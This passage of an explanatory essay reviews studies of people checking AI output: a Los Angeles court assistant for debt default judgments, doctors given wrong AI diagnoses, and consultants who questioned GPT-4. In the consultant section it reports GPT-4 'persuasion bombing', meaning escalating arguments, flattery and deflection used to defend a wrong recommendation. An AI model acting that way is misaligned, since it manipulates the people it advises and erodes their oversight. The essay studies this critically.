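Opposing lawyers found the errors in both withdrawn orders, but people sued over unpaid debts rarely have a lawyer and often never reply. When they don't reply, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a trial. The plaintiff can then take money from the person's wages or bank account. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. If the court's staff miss a defect in a case where the defendant hasn't responded, probably nobody else will catch it.

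Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant for these staff and tested it in a randomised trial with law students. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, which is better evidence for human review than the experiments on judges provide. They were looking for specific facts in a file, and the assistant cited the page where each fact was supposed to be.

### Fifty-five pages in four minutes

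Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lenders and try to collect them. According to the Debt Collection Lab, debt buyers have won judgments without producing rigorous documentation. Under California law, a court now "shall not enter" a default judgment for a debt buyer that has not backed its claims with sworn business records, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

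Worledge and colleagues studied seven requirements that the Los Angeles court checks. The debt buyer must give the date of the last payment, support it with sworn records, and have sued within four years of that date. It must also document the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt, the debtor's last known address, and every later sale of the debt. It must include a contract or monthly statement showing that the debtor agreed to the debt, and a declaration signed under penalty of perjury by someone who knows the records. The debt buyer may not request more money in the default judgment than in its original complaint.

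This work takes little legal judgment, but it does take time. The average file has about 55 pages, some scanned as images. Worledge and colleagues estimate from staff hours and caseloads that the court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case, or a little over four seconds per page.

To find out what gets past them, the team audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer. Three law students independently checked each file, and the majority answer on each requirement counted as correct. They found that:

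- 4 percent of the cases had major defects, such as an expired time limit, and the court should have refused judgment.
- 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.
- 32 percent had errors that the debt buyer should have had to correct first.

The court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, so a 4 percent error rate would mean about 1,200 people losing cases that the court should have refused. This estimate is rough because 4 percent of 188 is only seven or eight cases. But about half of the sample was selected at random, and the court had rejected none of those requests over the seven requirements, although six had major defects.

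The student auditors averaged 14 minutes per file. At that pace, checking 30,000 requests a year would take about 7,000 hours instead of the current 2,000. The workload may also grow. David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who worked on the assistant, told The New York Times in July 2026 that technology has made it cheaper to sue over small debts. Stanford's Rhode Center, which is developing the assistant with the court, regards Los Angeles as a national leader for having staff check these requests at all.

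### How the assistant finds its quotes

The assistant breaks each requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives a date of last payment. It answers each one in several steps:

1. Software turns the scanned file into text and stores it page by page.
2. A search picks out the four or ten pages most relevant to the question.
3. GPT-4.1, an older language model from OpenAI, copies out the quotes and tables needed to answer it.
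4. Ordinary software looks for each passage in the original file, replaces the model's copy with the exact text, and discards anything it cannot find.
5. The model receives only the surviving passages, recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and writes a short explanation with links to them.

In one example, the assistant recommends "Satisfied" and quotes the complaint as saying the last payment was on December 4, 2022. The reviewer can click the quote to see the page it came from, and then makes the decision.

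The fourth step would have stopped the false quotations in the CorMedix opinion, because the software would not have found them in the sources. The step cannot stop the model from misreading a genuine passage and does not help if the search missed the relevant page.

### What the trial found

The team recruited 66 law students and gave them an 80-minute training course designed with one of the court's research attorneys. They randomly assigned the students to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Both groups worked through the same checklist on a website, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations and quotes.

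Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. (The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) gives larger figures, 53 percent fewer errors and 33 percent less time. Those are the largest statistically significant improvements on any single requirement in an earlier draft, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026).)

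The published percentages make it possible to work out how many mistakes each group made. The analysis covers 204 case reviews per group, with seven requirements in each, for a total of 1,428 decisions:

| Requirement | Actual defects | Mistakes by students alone | Mistakes by the assistant alone | Mistakes by students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 45 | 27 | 24 |
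| Written-off balance | 14 | 29 | 12 | 11 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 31 | 23 | 16 |
| Sales of the debt | 6 | 25 | 17 | 14 |
| Amount requested | 18 | 20 | 14 | 19 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| All seven | 89 | 167 | 106 | 91 |

The assistant cut the students' mistakes by nearly half, to 91. But approving every request would have produced only 89, because most of the paperwork was in order. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of this kind of review. Rejecting a valid request usually means extra paperwork for a debt buyer, while approving a bad one can cost someone part of their wages.

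More encouragingly, students made fewer mistakes of both kinds with the assistant. Working alone, they caught 67 of the 89 defects and wrongly rejected 145 valid items. With the assistant, they caught 75 defects and wrongly rejected 77 valid items. This means they got better at telling good paperwork from bad, and did not just become more or less suspicious.

Most of the improvement came from fewer wrongful rejections. A student who can't find proof of an address in 55 pages may conclude it isn't there, and the assistant can correct this by showing the right page. The Los Angeles court has the opposite problem, since it rejects very little. The assistant might help the court catch many more defects than it helped the students catch, but the trial does not show this.

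There is very little evidence on the most serious defects, those that should bar judgment altogether. Each group's reviews included only 11 of them, and students correctly rejected eight (73 percent) without the assistant and nine (82 percent) with it. The gain was larger for excessive requests, which affect how much a person has to pay. Students caught 17 of 18 with the assistant and 11 without it. But students with the assistant also wrongly rejected more valid requests on this point, so their total number of mistakes hardly changed.

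### Catching the assistant's mistakes

Worledge and colleagues did not collect first answers from the students, so to measure over-reliance they compared students who saw a wrong recommendation with students who reviewed the same case without one. The students with the assistant rejected most of its wrong recommendations, but for each requirement they accepted a few on points that the unassisted students had judged correctly. Appropriate reliance was more common than over-reliance. The assisted students usually accepted correct recommendations, including many on points that the unassisted students had got wrong.

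It is less clear how much the students improved on the assistant. The assistant alone would have made 106 mistakes and the students using it made 91, a difference that was not statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught more than half of the assistant's mistakes, so they missed at most 52. At least 39 of their 91 mistakes must then have come from overriding correct recommendations, which cancelled much of the benefit of catching the assistant's errors.

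The trial's results are also hard to apply to the court. The students had never done this work, whereas court staff often have months of experience with hundreds of cases. The students also had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, which the court does not normally use in this form. Even without the assistant, they caught eight of the 11 defects that should have barred judgment, while the court caught none of the six in the random selection of requests. The cases were not the same, and judges may read some requirements less strictly, but a checklist and a few more minutes per case might help the court a great deal even without AI.

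The assistant could also help reviewers work within the court's time limit. The average time per requirement fell from about 49 to 37 seconds, which implies a drop from nearly six minutes per case to a little over four, close to what court staff have now. But students who know they have ten minutes may work differently from staff who have four, and nobody has tested the assistant under the shorter limit. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a shorter limit might increase the assistant's advantage in finding defects, because unassisted reviewers would have to leave more of the file unread.

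When time ran out, the website marked every unfinished item as satisfied. About 94 percent of the items were satisfied, so unfinished items were usually scored as correct, but any defect in them was missed. The unassisted students were slower and probably left more items unfinished. If so, the rule made the assistant's effect on accuracy look smaller and its effect on catching defects look larger.

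Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each should have produced nearly 400 reviews per group, but Worledge and colleagues analysed only 204 and do not explain why. The answer key was also imperfect. The students who did the audit agreed with each other only 88 percent of the time on the last payment and time limit, so some of the mistakes in the table may be reasonable disagreements.

### Evidence and explanations

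An AI can support its answer with a passage the reviewer can look up or with an argument that sounds convincing. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI is asked whether a maze has a way out. If it only answers yes, the person has to trust it or solve the maze, but if it also draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall.

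A quote from a debt file, like the drawn path, is easier to check than to find. Finding the date of last payment may take several minutes, but checking it on a highlighted page takes seconds. A persuasive explanation doesn't provide an independent check, because it comes from the same model as the answer and may repeat the same mistake. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

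Fok and Weld add that the maze can be verified in only one direction, since a path that hits a wall does not prove that there is no other way out. Similarly, a reviewer of a debt file can quickly check whether a quote satisfies a requirement, but must search the whole file to confirm that a document is missing. This suits the court fairly well, because its most harmful mistake is to approve a bad claim, and the assistant has to support each approval with a quote. But a genuine quote can still mislead a reviewer who opens only the document it came from. For example, the complaint might give a different payment date from the account records.

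Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested retrieved passages on their own in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. In their study, 162 members of the public checked AI answers about science articles, and 30 percent of the answers were wrong. People who saw three relevant paragraphs were about as accurate as people who had the whole article, and took 33 seconds per answer instead of 46. On answers that combined facts from several places, people with the whole article seemed to do somewhat better, though the difference could have been chance. Citations can also help when the evidence is a calculation. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), people rated wrong claims about website data as less accurate when they could see the steps behind each number than when they saw computer code or no explanation.

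These experiments make it plausible that the quotes helped the law students catch the assistant's mistakes, but the Los Angeles trial didn't test this, because no group saw the recommendations without the quotes. Reviewers also have to open citations to benefit from them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), chatbot users hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references.

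Law students in a four-hour session had good reason to look at the quotes, but court staff who have used the assistant for months and found it right about 93 percent of the time may stop looking at them. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, partly to see whether over-reliance develops. The project received new funding in August 2026 to test the assistant at the court, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026).

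## Doctors shown wrong AI diagnoses

A doctor who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis usually can't check it against a single cited page, as a reviewer of a debt file can, because the evidence is the whole case and the same symptoms can fit several diseases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to a machine's answer when it is harder to verify. Doctors might therefore catch fewer errors than the law students in Los Angeles did, despite knowing far more about their subject.

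### Planted errors in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using ordinary reference material and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Half of the doctors were offered unaltered recommendations. The other half were offered recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six vignettes.

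Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to graded the answers. They looked at the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. They also recorded whether the doctor's leading diagnosis was correct:

| Measure | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95 percent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
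| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than simple subtraction would give.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was twice the average loss, or 28 points on the reasoning score. The doctors would then have got the leading diagnosis right in between 54 and 62 percent of the flawed cases, depending on whether one doubles the adjusted or the raw difference.

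Only about 70 percent of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors. Bad advice can't mislead a doctor who doesn't read it, so the loss among those who read it was probably nearer 40 points per flawed case (28 divided by 0.7).

But not all of that loss is over-reliance. Some doctors in the first group presumably got a case right only because ChatGPT did, and similar doctors in the second group would have got it wrong even with no advice. The 14 points therefore combine the harm of bad advice with the absence of good advice, and the study can't separate the two because no group worked without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic experiment with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably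 this refers to the odds), while wrong support pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. So at least part of the gap in Pakistan is probably harm from the wrong advice.

### What training and experience add

Wrong AI advice still misled doctors in the trial after 20 hours of AI training. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial does not show whether the training helped. To find out, researchers would have to give the same planted errors to untrained doctors.

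In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students took a much shorter course. They heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked with a chatbot in a web exercise. They did not reliably distinguish between when the chatbot helped them and when it misled them.

Training may still have other benefits. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models after AI-literacy training. But getting more out of correct answers is a different skill from spotting wrong ones, and a course that mainly tells doctors to be critical may only make them reject more answers, both right and wrong. Pakistan's judges learned to use JudgeGPT for tasks on which mistakes are easy to see, but doctors who want help with a diagnosis have less scope to choose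 such tasks.

Clinical experience seems to help more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

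| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly mattered when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would see no reason to prefer senior ones as reviewers. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones, but they still got most of the images wrong.

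Rosbach and colleagues, who had pathologists estimate tumour cells with and without AI, also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on it. Across four bands of experience, from less than five years of practice to more than 15, each step up was associated with 0.06 less weight on the AI's estimate. That implies a difference of 0.18 between the lowest and highest bands, although only two of the 28 participants were in the lowest. The result doesn't necessarily mean that experienced pathologists were better at judging when to rely on the AI.

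### A traffic light from three other models

In 2026, Qazi and colleagues ran a follow-up trial in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1. This time they tested a warning, which consisted of an accuracy figure and a traffic light derived from three other AI models. It raised the doctors' scores by 7.6 points.

A general accuracy figure can only correct doctors' overall trust in the chatbot, while a light that changes from case to case can also indicate which answers to distrust. The 7.6 points measure the combined effect of the two signals, so they don't show how much each contributed.

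The light can also be wrong. A red light on a correct answer invites a wrongful override, while a green light on a wrong answer encourages the doctor to stop checking just when checking is needed. Suppose that the light turns red for a share *d* of the wrong answers, and that doctors catch a share *r* of the wrong answers marked red and a share *g* of those marked green. Their overall catch rate is then

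*dr* + (1 − *d*)*g*

Suppose doctors catch 50 percent of wrong answers without the light. With it, they catch 90 percent of the wrong answers marked red but only 10 percent of those marked green. Their overall catch rate rises to 74 percent if the light marks 80 percent of wrong answers red, but falls to 42 percent if it marks only 40 percent red. In this example, the light has to mark more than half of the wrong answers red to raise the catch rate.

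The light flags more wrong diagnoses when the models make different mistakes. Models that learned from much of the same text may be wrong about a rare disease in the same way, and would then all approve the same wrong answer. When a researcher plants an error by replacing a chatbot's correct diagnosis with a wrong one, other models have no particular tendency to make the same mistake, so they will probably disagree with it. The light may therefore look better in a trial with planted errors than it would on the chatbot's own errors. A hospital could check this fairly cheaply by collecting real cases that its chatbot got wrong and counting how many the light marks red.

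### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Doctors may also fail to correct AI errors because they are in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the rest, so the study did not need planted errors.

The researchers measured automation bias by counting the correct judgments that moved to the wrong side of the 25 percent threshold, and anchoring by the weight of the AI's estimate in the final answer:

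| Judgments made with AI | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overturned | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those 19 judgments | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight of the pathologist's own estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Average error in all judgments | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

Time pressure moved the pathologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not lead more of them to cross the 25 percent threshold. Anchoring can grow without any increase in automation bias, because someone who moves from 45 to 35 percent is still above the threshold. A hospital that counts only reversed decisions would miss this shift, which would matter wherever the exact percentage is used.

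Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the overturned judgments worse but no more frequent. The evidence for both claims is weak. Each group had only 19 such judgments, and their errors typically varied by about 20 points, so the eight-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. Counts this small also can't rule out a moderate increase in frequency. The rise in overall reliance on the AI is better supported, since it was statistically significant across the 28 pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists usually feel pressed by the number of specimens waiting, not by a timer on each one.

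The pathologists' confidence would not have been a good guide to the errors. They felt surer of their estimates with the AI than without it (3.64 compared with 3.30 on a five-point scale), and they relied on it more in the judgments they felt surest about. Higher confidence in the earlier, unaided round was associated with slightly less reliance on it. Reviewers who rate their confidence only after seeing the AI's answer may partly be reporting that they agree with it.

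### When the AI's answer comes first

The pathologists all made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if doctors make a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's, within a single sitting. The team, led from Columbia University, showed 153 primary care doctors 12 photographs of skin conditions each and asked for up to three diagnoses per photograph. An AI system that was right about 80 percent of the time offered its own diagnosis.

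Some doctors answered on their own and then again after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Others saw it from the start and later reconsidered their answers with it hidden. Along with the diagnosis, some doctors saw only a confidence figure, while others also saw a heat map of the image, similar photographs or a written explanation from a language model.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department about the version of the study published in Nature Medicine, reports that clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. The effect was largest when the AI gave written explanations. In the preprint, the share of doctors given these explanations whom the researchers classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first.

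The preprint's detailed results make this look less certain. Each of the eight combinations of order and explanation had only about 19 doctors, so a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people. After the researchers adjusted for the doctors' backgrounds and other factors, the difference shrank to 12 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15 times in 100. Doctors who saw only the diagnosis and a confidence figure deferred equally in either order. The order also made no significant difference to final accuracy.

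Xu and colleagues' measure of deference can also count doctors who ignored the AI. It labeled doctors deferential if they got cases right only when the AI was right, and got every case wrong when the AI was wrong. But the photographs were so hard that doctors working without help put the right disease first only 11.5 percent of the time. Each doctor saw two or three wrong AI diagnoses, and a doctor with that accuracy who ignored the AI would get all of those cases wrong about 70 to 80 percent of the time. Most such doctors would therefore count as deferential. Random assignment should spread them evenly between the two orders, so the comparison is still fair, but they add a lot of noise to a small sample.

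The doctors' low accuracy also weakens the study's conclusion that doctors resist wrong AI advice. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only when a doctor would otherwise have been right, and these doctors seldom were. The researchers also tested 623 members of the public on an easier question, whether a photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They got about 70 percent right without AI, so their accuracy had more room to fall. Wrong advice lowered it by 14.6 points when it came without an explanation and by 21.1 points when a language model explained it.

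Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to medical expertise. As further evidence, they report that 320 medical students who did the doctors' version of the task were more often deferential than the doctors. But students who know less dermatology will also make more mistakes that the AI didn't cause, and the measure counts those as deference too. The mammogram experiment is better evidence that expertise protects people, because even the inexperienced radiologists could do the task.

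### Writing down a diagnosis beforehand

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The anchoring experiments on judges suggested the same remedy.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) showed 70 US physicians an AI's analysis either before or after they judged each case themselves. The AI, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, analysed each case, listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticised both analyses. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent on average. Those who judged first scored 75 percent before they saw it and 82 percent afterwards.

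The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the doctors who judged first scored 8.9 points lower than those who saw the AI's analysis first (95 percent range about 1 to 16 points). These decisions matter most to a patient, and the remedy of judging first appears to have made them worse in this trial.

One likely reason is that the AI was usually right. Working alone, it scored about 87 percent, compared with the doctors' 75, and nobody had planted errors in its answers. In most disagreements, the doctor would have done better to accept the AI's answer. Doctors can also anchor on a diagnosis they have already written down, which helps when the AI is wrong but hurts when it is right.

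The AI also anchored on the doctors' answers. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model did not always follow its instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3 percent when the AI had. An AI influenced by a doctor's diagnosis is less likely to correct it, so a hospital that wants both opinions should have doctors record theirs where the model cannot see them.

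Recording a first answer also shows the effect of the AI's advice. After reading the advice, doctors who had judged first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases, lower in 12 and the same in 83. Judging first took about a minute longer per case, or about a minute and a half excluding doctors who did not follow the instructions. The extra time seems worthwhile for a difficult diagnosis, even if the only benefit is a record of when the advice does harm.

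These studies don't show whether doctors catch more AI errors when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues varied the order and included wrong AI answers, but their doctors knew too little about the photographs for the result to mean much. Everett and colleagues used cases the doctors could handle but did not measure what happened when the AI was wrong. A better test would plant errors, as the trial in Pakistan did, and compare both orders on cases that most doctors can solve alone.

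### When errors are rare

One group of doctors in Pakistan received seriously wrong AI advice in half of their cases, and few hospitals would keep a system that erred that often. If each flawed case lowers the score by 28 points, errors in half of cases lower the average by 14 points, while errors in 5 percent would lower it by only 1.4. Correct advice in the other 95 percent could easily make up for that.

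The results from Xu and colleagues' lay participants show how the balance changes. With a language model's explanation, correct advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the average gain in points is

13.4*a* − 21.1(1 − *a*)

The average gain is zero when the AI's accuracy, *a*, is about 0.61. The AI in the experiment was right 83 percent of the time, and people gained nearly eight points on average. If they had relied in the same way on an AI that was right only half the time, they would have lost nearly four points. A trial with many AI errors can therefore make a useful system look harmful.

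But each individual error may be more likely to get through when errors are rare. This can happen even to a reviewer who behaves sensibly and never gets bored. Take the reviewer from the arithmetic of review, who caught 60 percent of errors and wrongly overrode 2 percent of correct answers. Suppose this person keeps the same ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but adjusts how readily they reject an answer so as to make as few mistakes as possible overall. The simple version of signal detection theory then gives these results:

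| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Catch rate | Wrongful overrides | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 12% | 500 | 124 |
| 5% | 45% | 0.8% | 50 | 35 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 10 | 9 |

When nearly all of the AI's answers are right, even an odd-looking answer is probably right, so a sensible reviewer needs stronger evidence before rejecting it. The share of errors caught falls from 88 to 20 percent, even though the reviewer is just as skilled and careful. Doctors who consider a missed cancer worse than an unnecessary test should reject answers more readily than this reviewer, but they would still catch a smaller share of errors as errors became rarer.

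Errors were more frequent in the Pakistan experiment than they would be with a good system in a clinic, so the 14-point loss is probably much larger than the average loss from such a system. The doctors resisted roughly half of the planted errors, but doctors in a clinic may resist a smaller share. How much smaller depends on whether the doctors in the experiment noticed that the advice was often wrong, and many may not have, since each saw only three flawed cases. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which is a little more like working with a system they had some reason to trust.

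### Correct advice that doctors don't use

Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting an AI's correct answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians up to six case vignettes, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 30), and they report that it also outperformed the doctors with access.

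Many of the doctors in the 2024 trial may never have seen the model's best answers. A chatbot's reply depends on what the user types, and one proposed explanation for the result was that the doctors had little practice at writing prompts. In a later trial, Everett and colleagues used the same vignettes and scoring but had doctors paste in the whole case, and those doctors came within a few points of the AI's score. The comparison is imperfect because the later trial used a specially designed system and its participants had more experience of AI (only 8 percent had never used a generative model, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial). Still, it suggests that much of the 2024 gap arose because doctors failed to obtain good advice, and less of it because they rejected advice they saw.

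The skin photographs provide better evidence that doctors reject AI diagnoses, because every doctor had the AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI was right about 80 percent of the time. After seeing its diagnosis, the doctors included the right disease among their three diagnoses in about 60 percent of cases, but put it first in only about 33 percent. They often seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without believing it enough to put it first.

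This lowered their accuracy far more than over-reliance could have. The AI was wrong in about a fifth of cases, and the doctors alone were right in 11.5 percent, so even if they had abandoned every correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, they would have lost only about two percentage points. They lost more than 40 by not putting the AI's correct diagnoses first. They would have been much more accurate on this task if they had copied the AI, though they may have had good reason to hesitate, since they were working from a photograph without a patient or a medical history.

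Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reported in August 2026 that a review of 52 clinical studies found no advantage for teams of physicians and AI over AI alone. It also described algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on algorithm aversion have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

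The independence that helps the most experienced doctors resist wrong answers could also lead them to reject right ones, which complicates the case for choosing them as reviewers. In the mammogram experiment, however, the very experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions, and when the suggestion was right they rated 82.3 percent of the images correctly, slightly more than their junior colleagues did. They may have done this by reading the images well themselves, so their score does not prove that they were willing to take good advice.

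## Consultants who challenged the model's answer

A reviewer who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it for a justification, which a bail judge cannot do with a risk score. In 2023, dozens of consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned GPT-4 in this way while working on a business problem that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong.

### Better memos, more wrong answers

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) asked each of 373 consultants to advise the head of a fictional company on which of its three clothing brands to invest in. The task was part of a larger experiment. The consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data, along with notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the right answer. The consultants had good reason to try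 hard because their results could affect their bonuses.

The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some videos and documents on how to use it well:

| Group | Consultants | Correct recommendation | Average time | Graders' score for the memo (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
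| GPT-4 and guidance | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Unlike the trial of planted errors in Pakistan, this experiment included a group without AI, which did best. Among consultants who would have been right alone, GPT-4 misled about 16 percent of those without the guidance and 29 percent of those with it, assuming it corrected nobody's mistakes. If it corrected some, it must have misled more. Most consultants who had GPT-4 still got the right answer, either by rejecting its advice or by doing the analysis themselves.

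The guidance did not help the consultants notice the error. It may even have made them rely on GPT-4 more, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two GPT-4 groups about 8 times in 100.

These figures come from a single problem that GPT-4 was unusually bad at, so they do not show how AI affects consulting in general. Other consultants in the experiment worked faster and better with GPT-4 than without it on 18 product-development tasks that suited the model.

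BCG consultants and business students graded the memos for coherence and persuasiveness without knowing which brand was the right choice. Memos that recommended the wrong brand averaged 5.3 when consultants wrote them without AI. Wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher after statistical adjustment, which puts them near 7, above the average of 6.0 for correct memos written without AI. The comparison is rough because only 20 consultants without AI got the answer wrong. Still, a manager who judged these memos by how well they were argued would probably have preferred a wrong one written with GPT-4 to a right one written without AI.

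### What GPT-4 wrote back

Steven Randazzo and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, studied the chat logs, focusing on 72 consultants who had tried to validate GPT-4's output, according to Walsh's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Some accounts, such as Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, mention 244 consultants, the number who had GPT-4 for this problem. The 72 are about 30 percent of that group. The others may have checked GPT-4's work outside the chat, or not at all.

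According to Skills4Good AI's summary of the study, the consultants challenged GPT-4's answers 132 times, an average of just under two per consultant. They checked facts, exposed inconsistencies or openly disagreed. For example, a consultant might ask GPT-4 to recalculate a growth rate, point out that its conclusion conflicts with an interview, or argue for a different brand.

Walsh describes three stages in GPT-4's replies. It first repeated its recommendation with more statistics and supporting information. If the consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered the consultant and promised transparency, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". Skills4Good AI reports that GPT-4 escalated in all 132 attempts.

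In one exchange that Walsh quotes, GPT-4 answered a challenge with "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data". The researchers classify this as deflecting responsibility. It may have been, but if the consultant had never pasted in the spreadsheet, the reply was true and useful. Many of the other tactics are just as ambiguous, because an honest analyst with a good answer would also show calculations, compare figures and admit a small mistake. GPT-4's replies were a problem because the recommendation they supported was wrong, which nobody could tell from their style.

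### Did the replies change anyone's mind?

The researchers measured GPT-4's rhetoric, not its effect on the consultants. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says only that the volume of unrequested analysis "could" lead users to override their own judgment. Randazzo goes further in Walsh's article, describing people who are persuaded or worn down until they accept the output. But Walsh doesn't report how many of the 72 consultants chose the wrong brand, or how many changed their minds after a reply.

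The lower accuracy of the consultants with GPT-4 does not show whether the model's replies persuaded those who challenged it, because the result also covers people who accepted the first answer without argument. Even a count of wrong recommendations among the 72 would be hard to interpret, because people who challenge an answer may already suspect that it is wrong. They could be more accurate than other users even if the replies persuade some of them.

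A better test would give everyone the same wrong answer and randomly vary how the model responds to a challenge. One version could argue for its recommendation, and another could neutrally list the evidence on each side. If more people kept the wrong answer with the first version, the rhetoric would be the likely cause. The chat logs show that questioning GPT-4 often failed to expose its error, but without such a comparison they can't show that questioning it made the consultants worse off.

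A companion study offers indirect evidence. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, reports that the researchers sorted the 244 consultants by how they worked:

- 60 percent worked in a continuous dialogue with GPT-4, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes pushing back.
- 27 percent handed over nearly the whole task.
- 14 percent did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 only for specific help.

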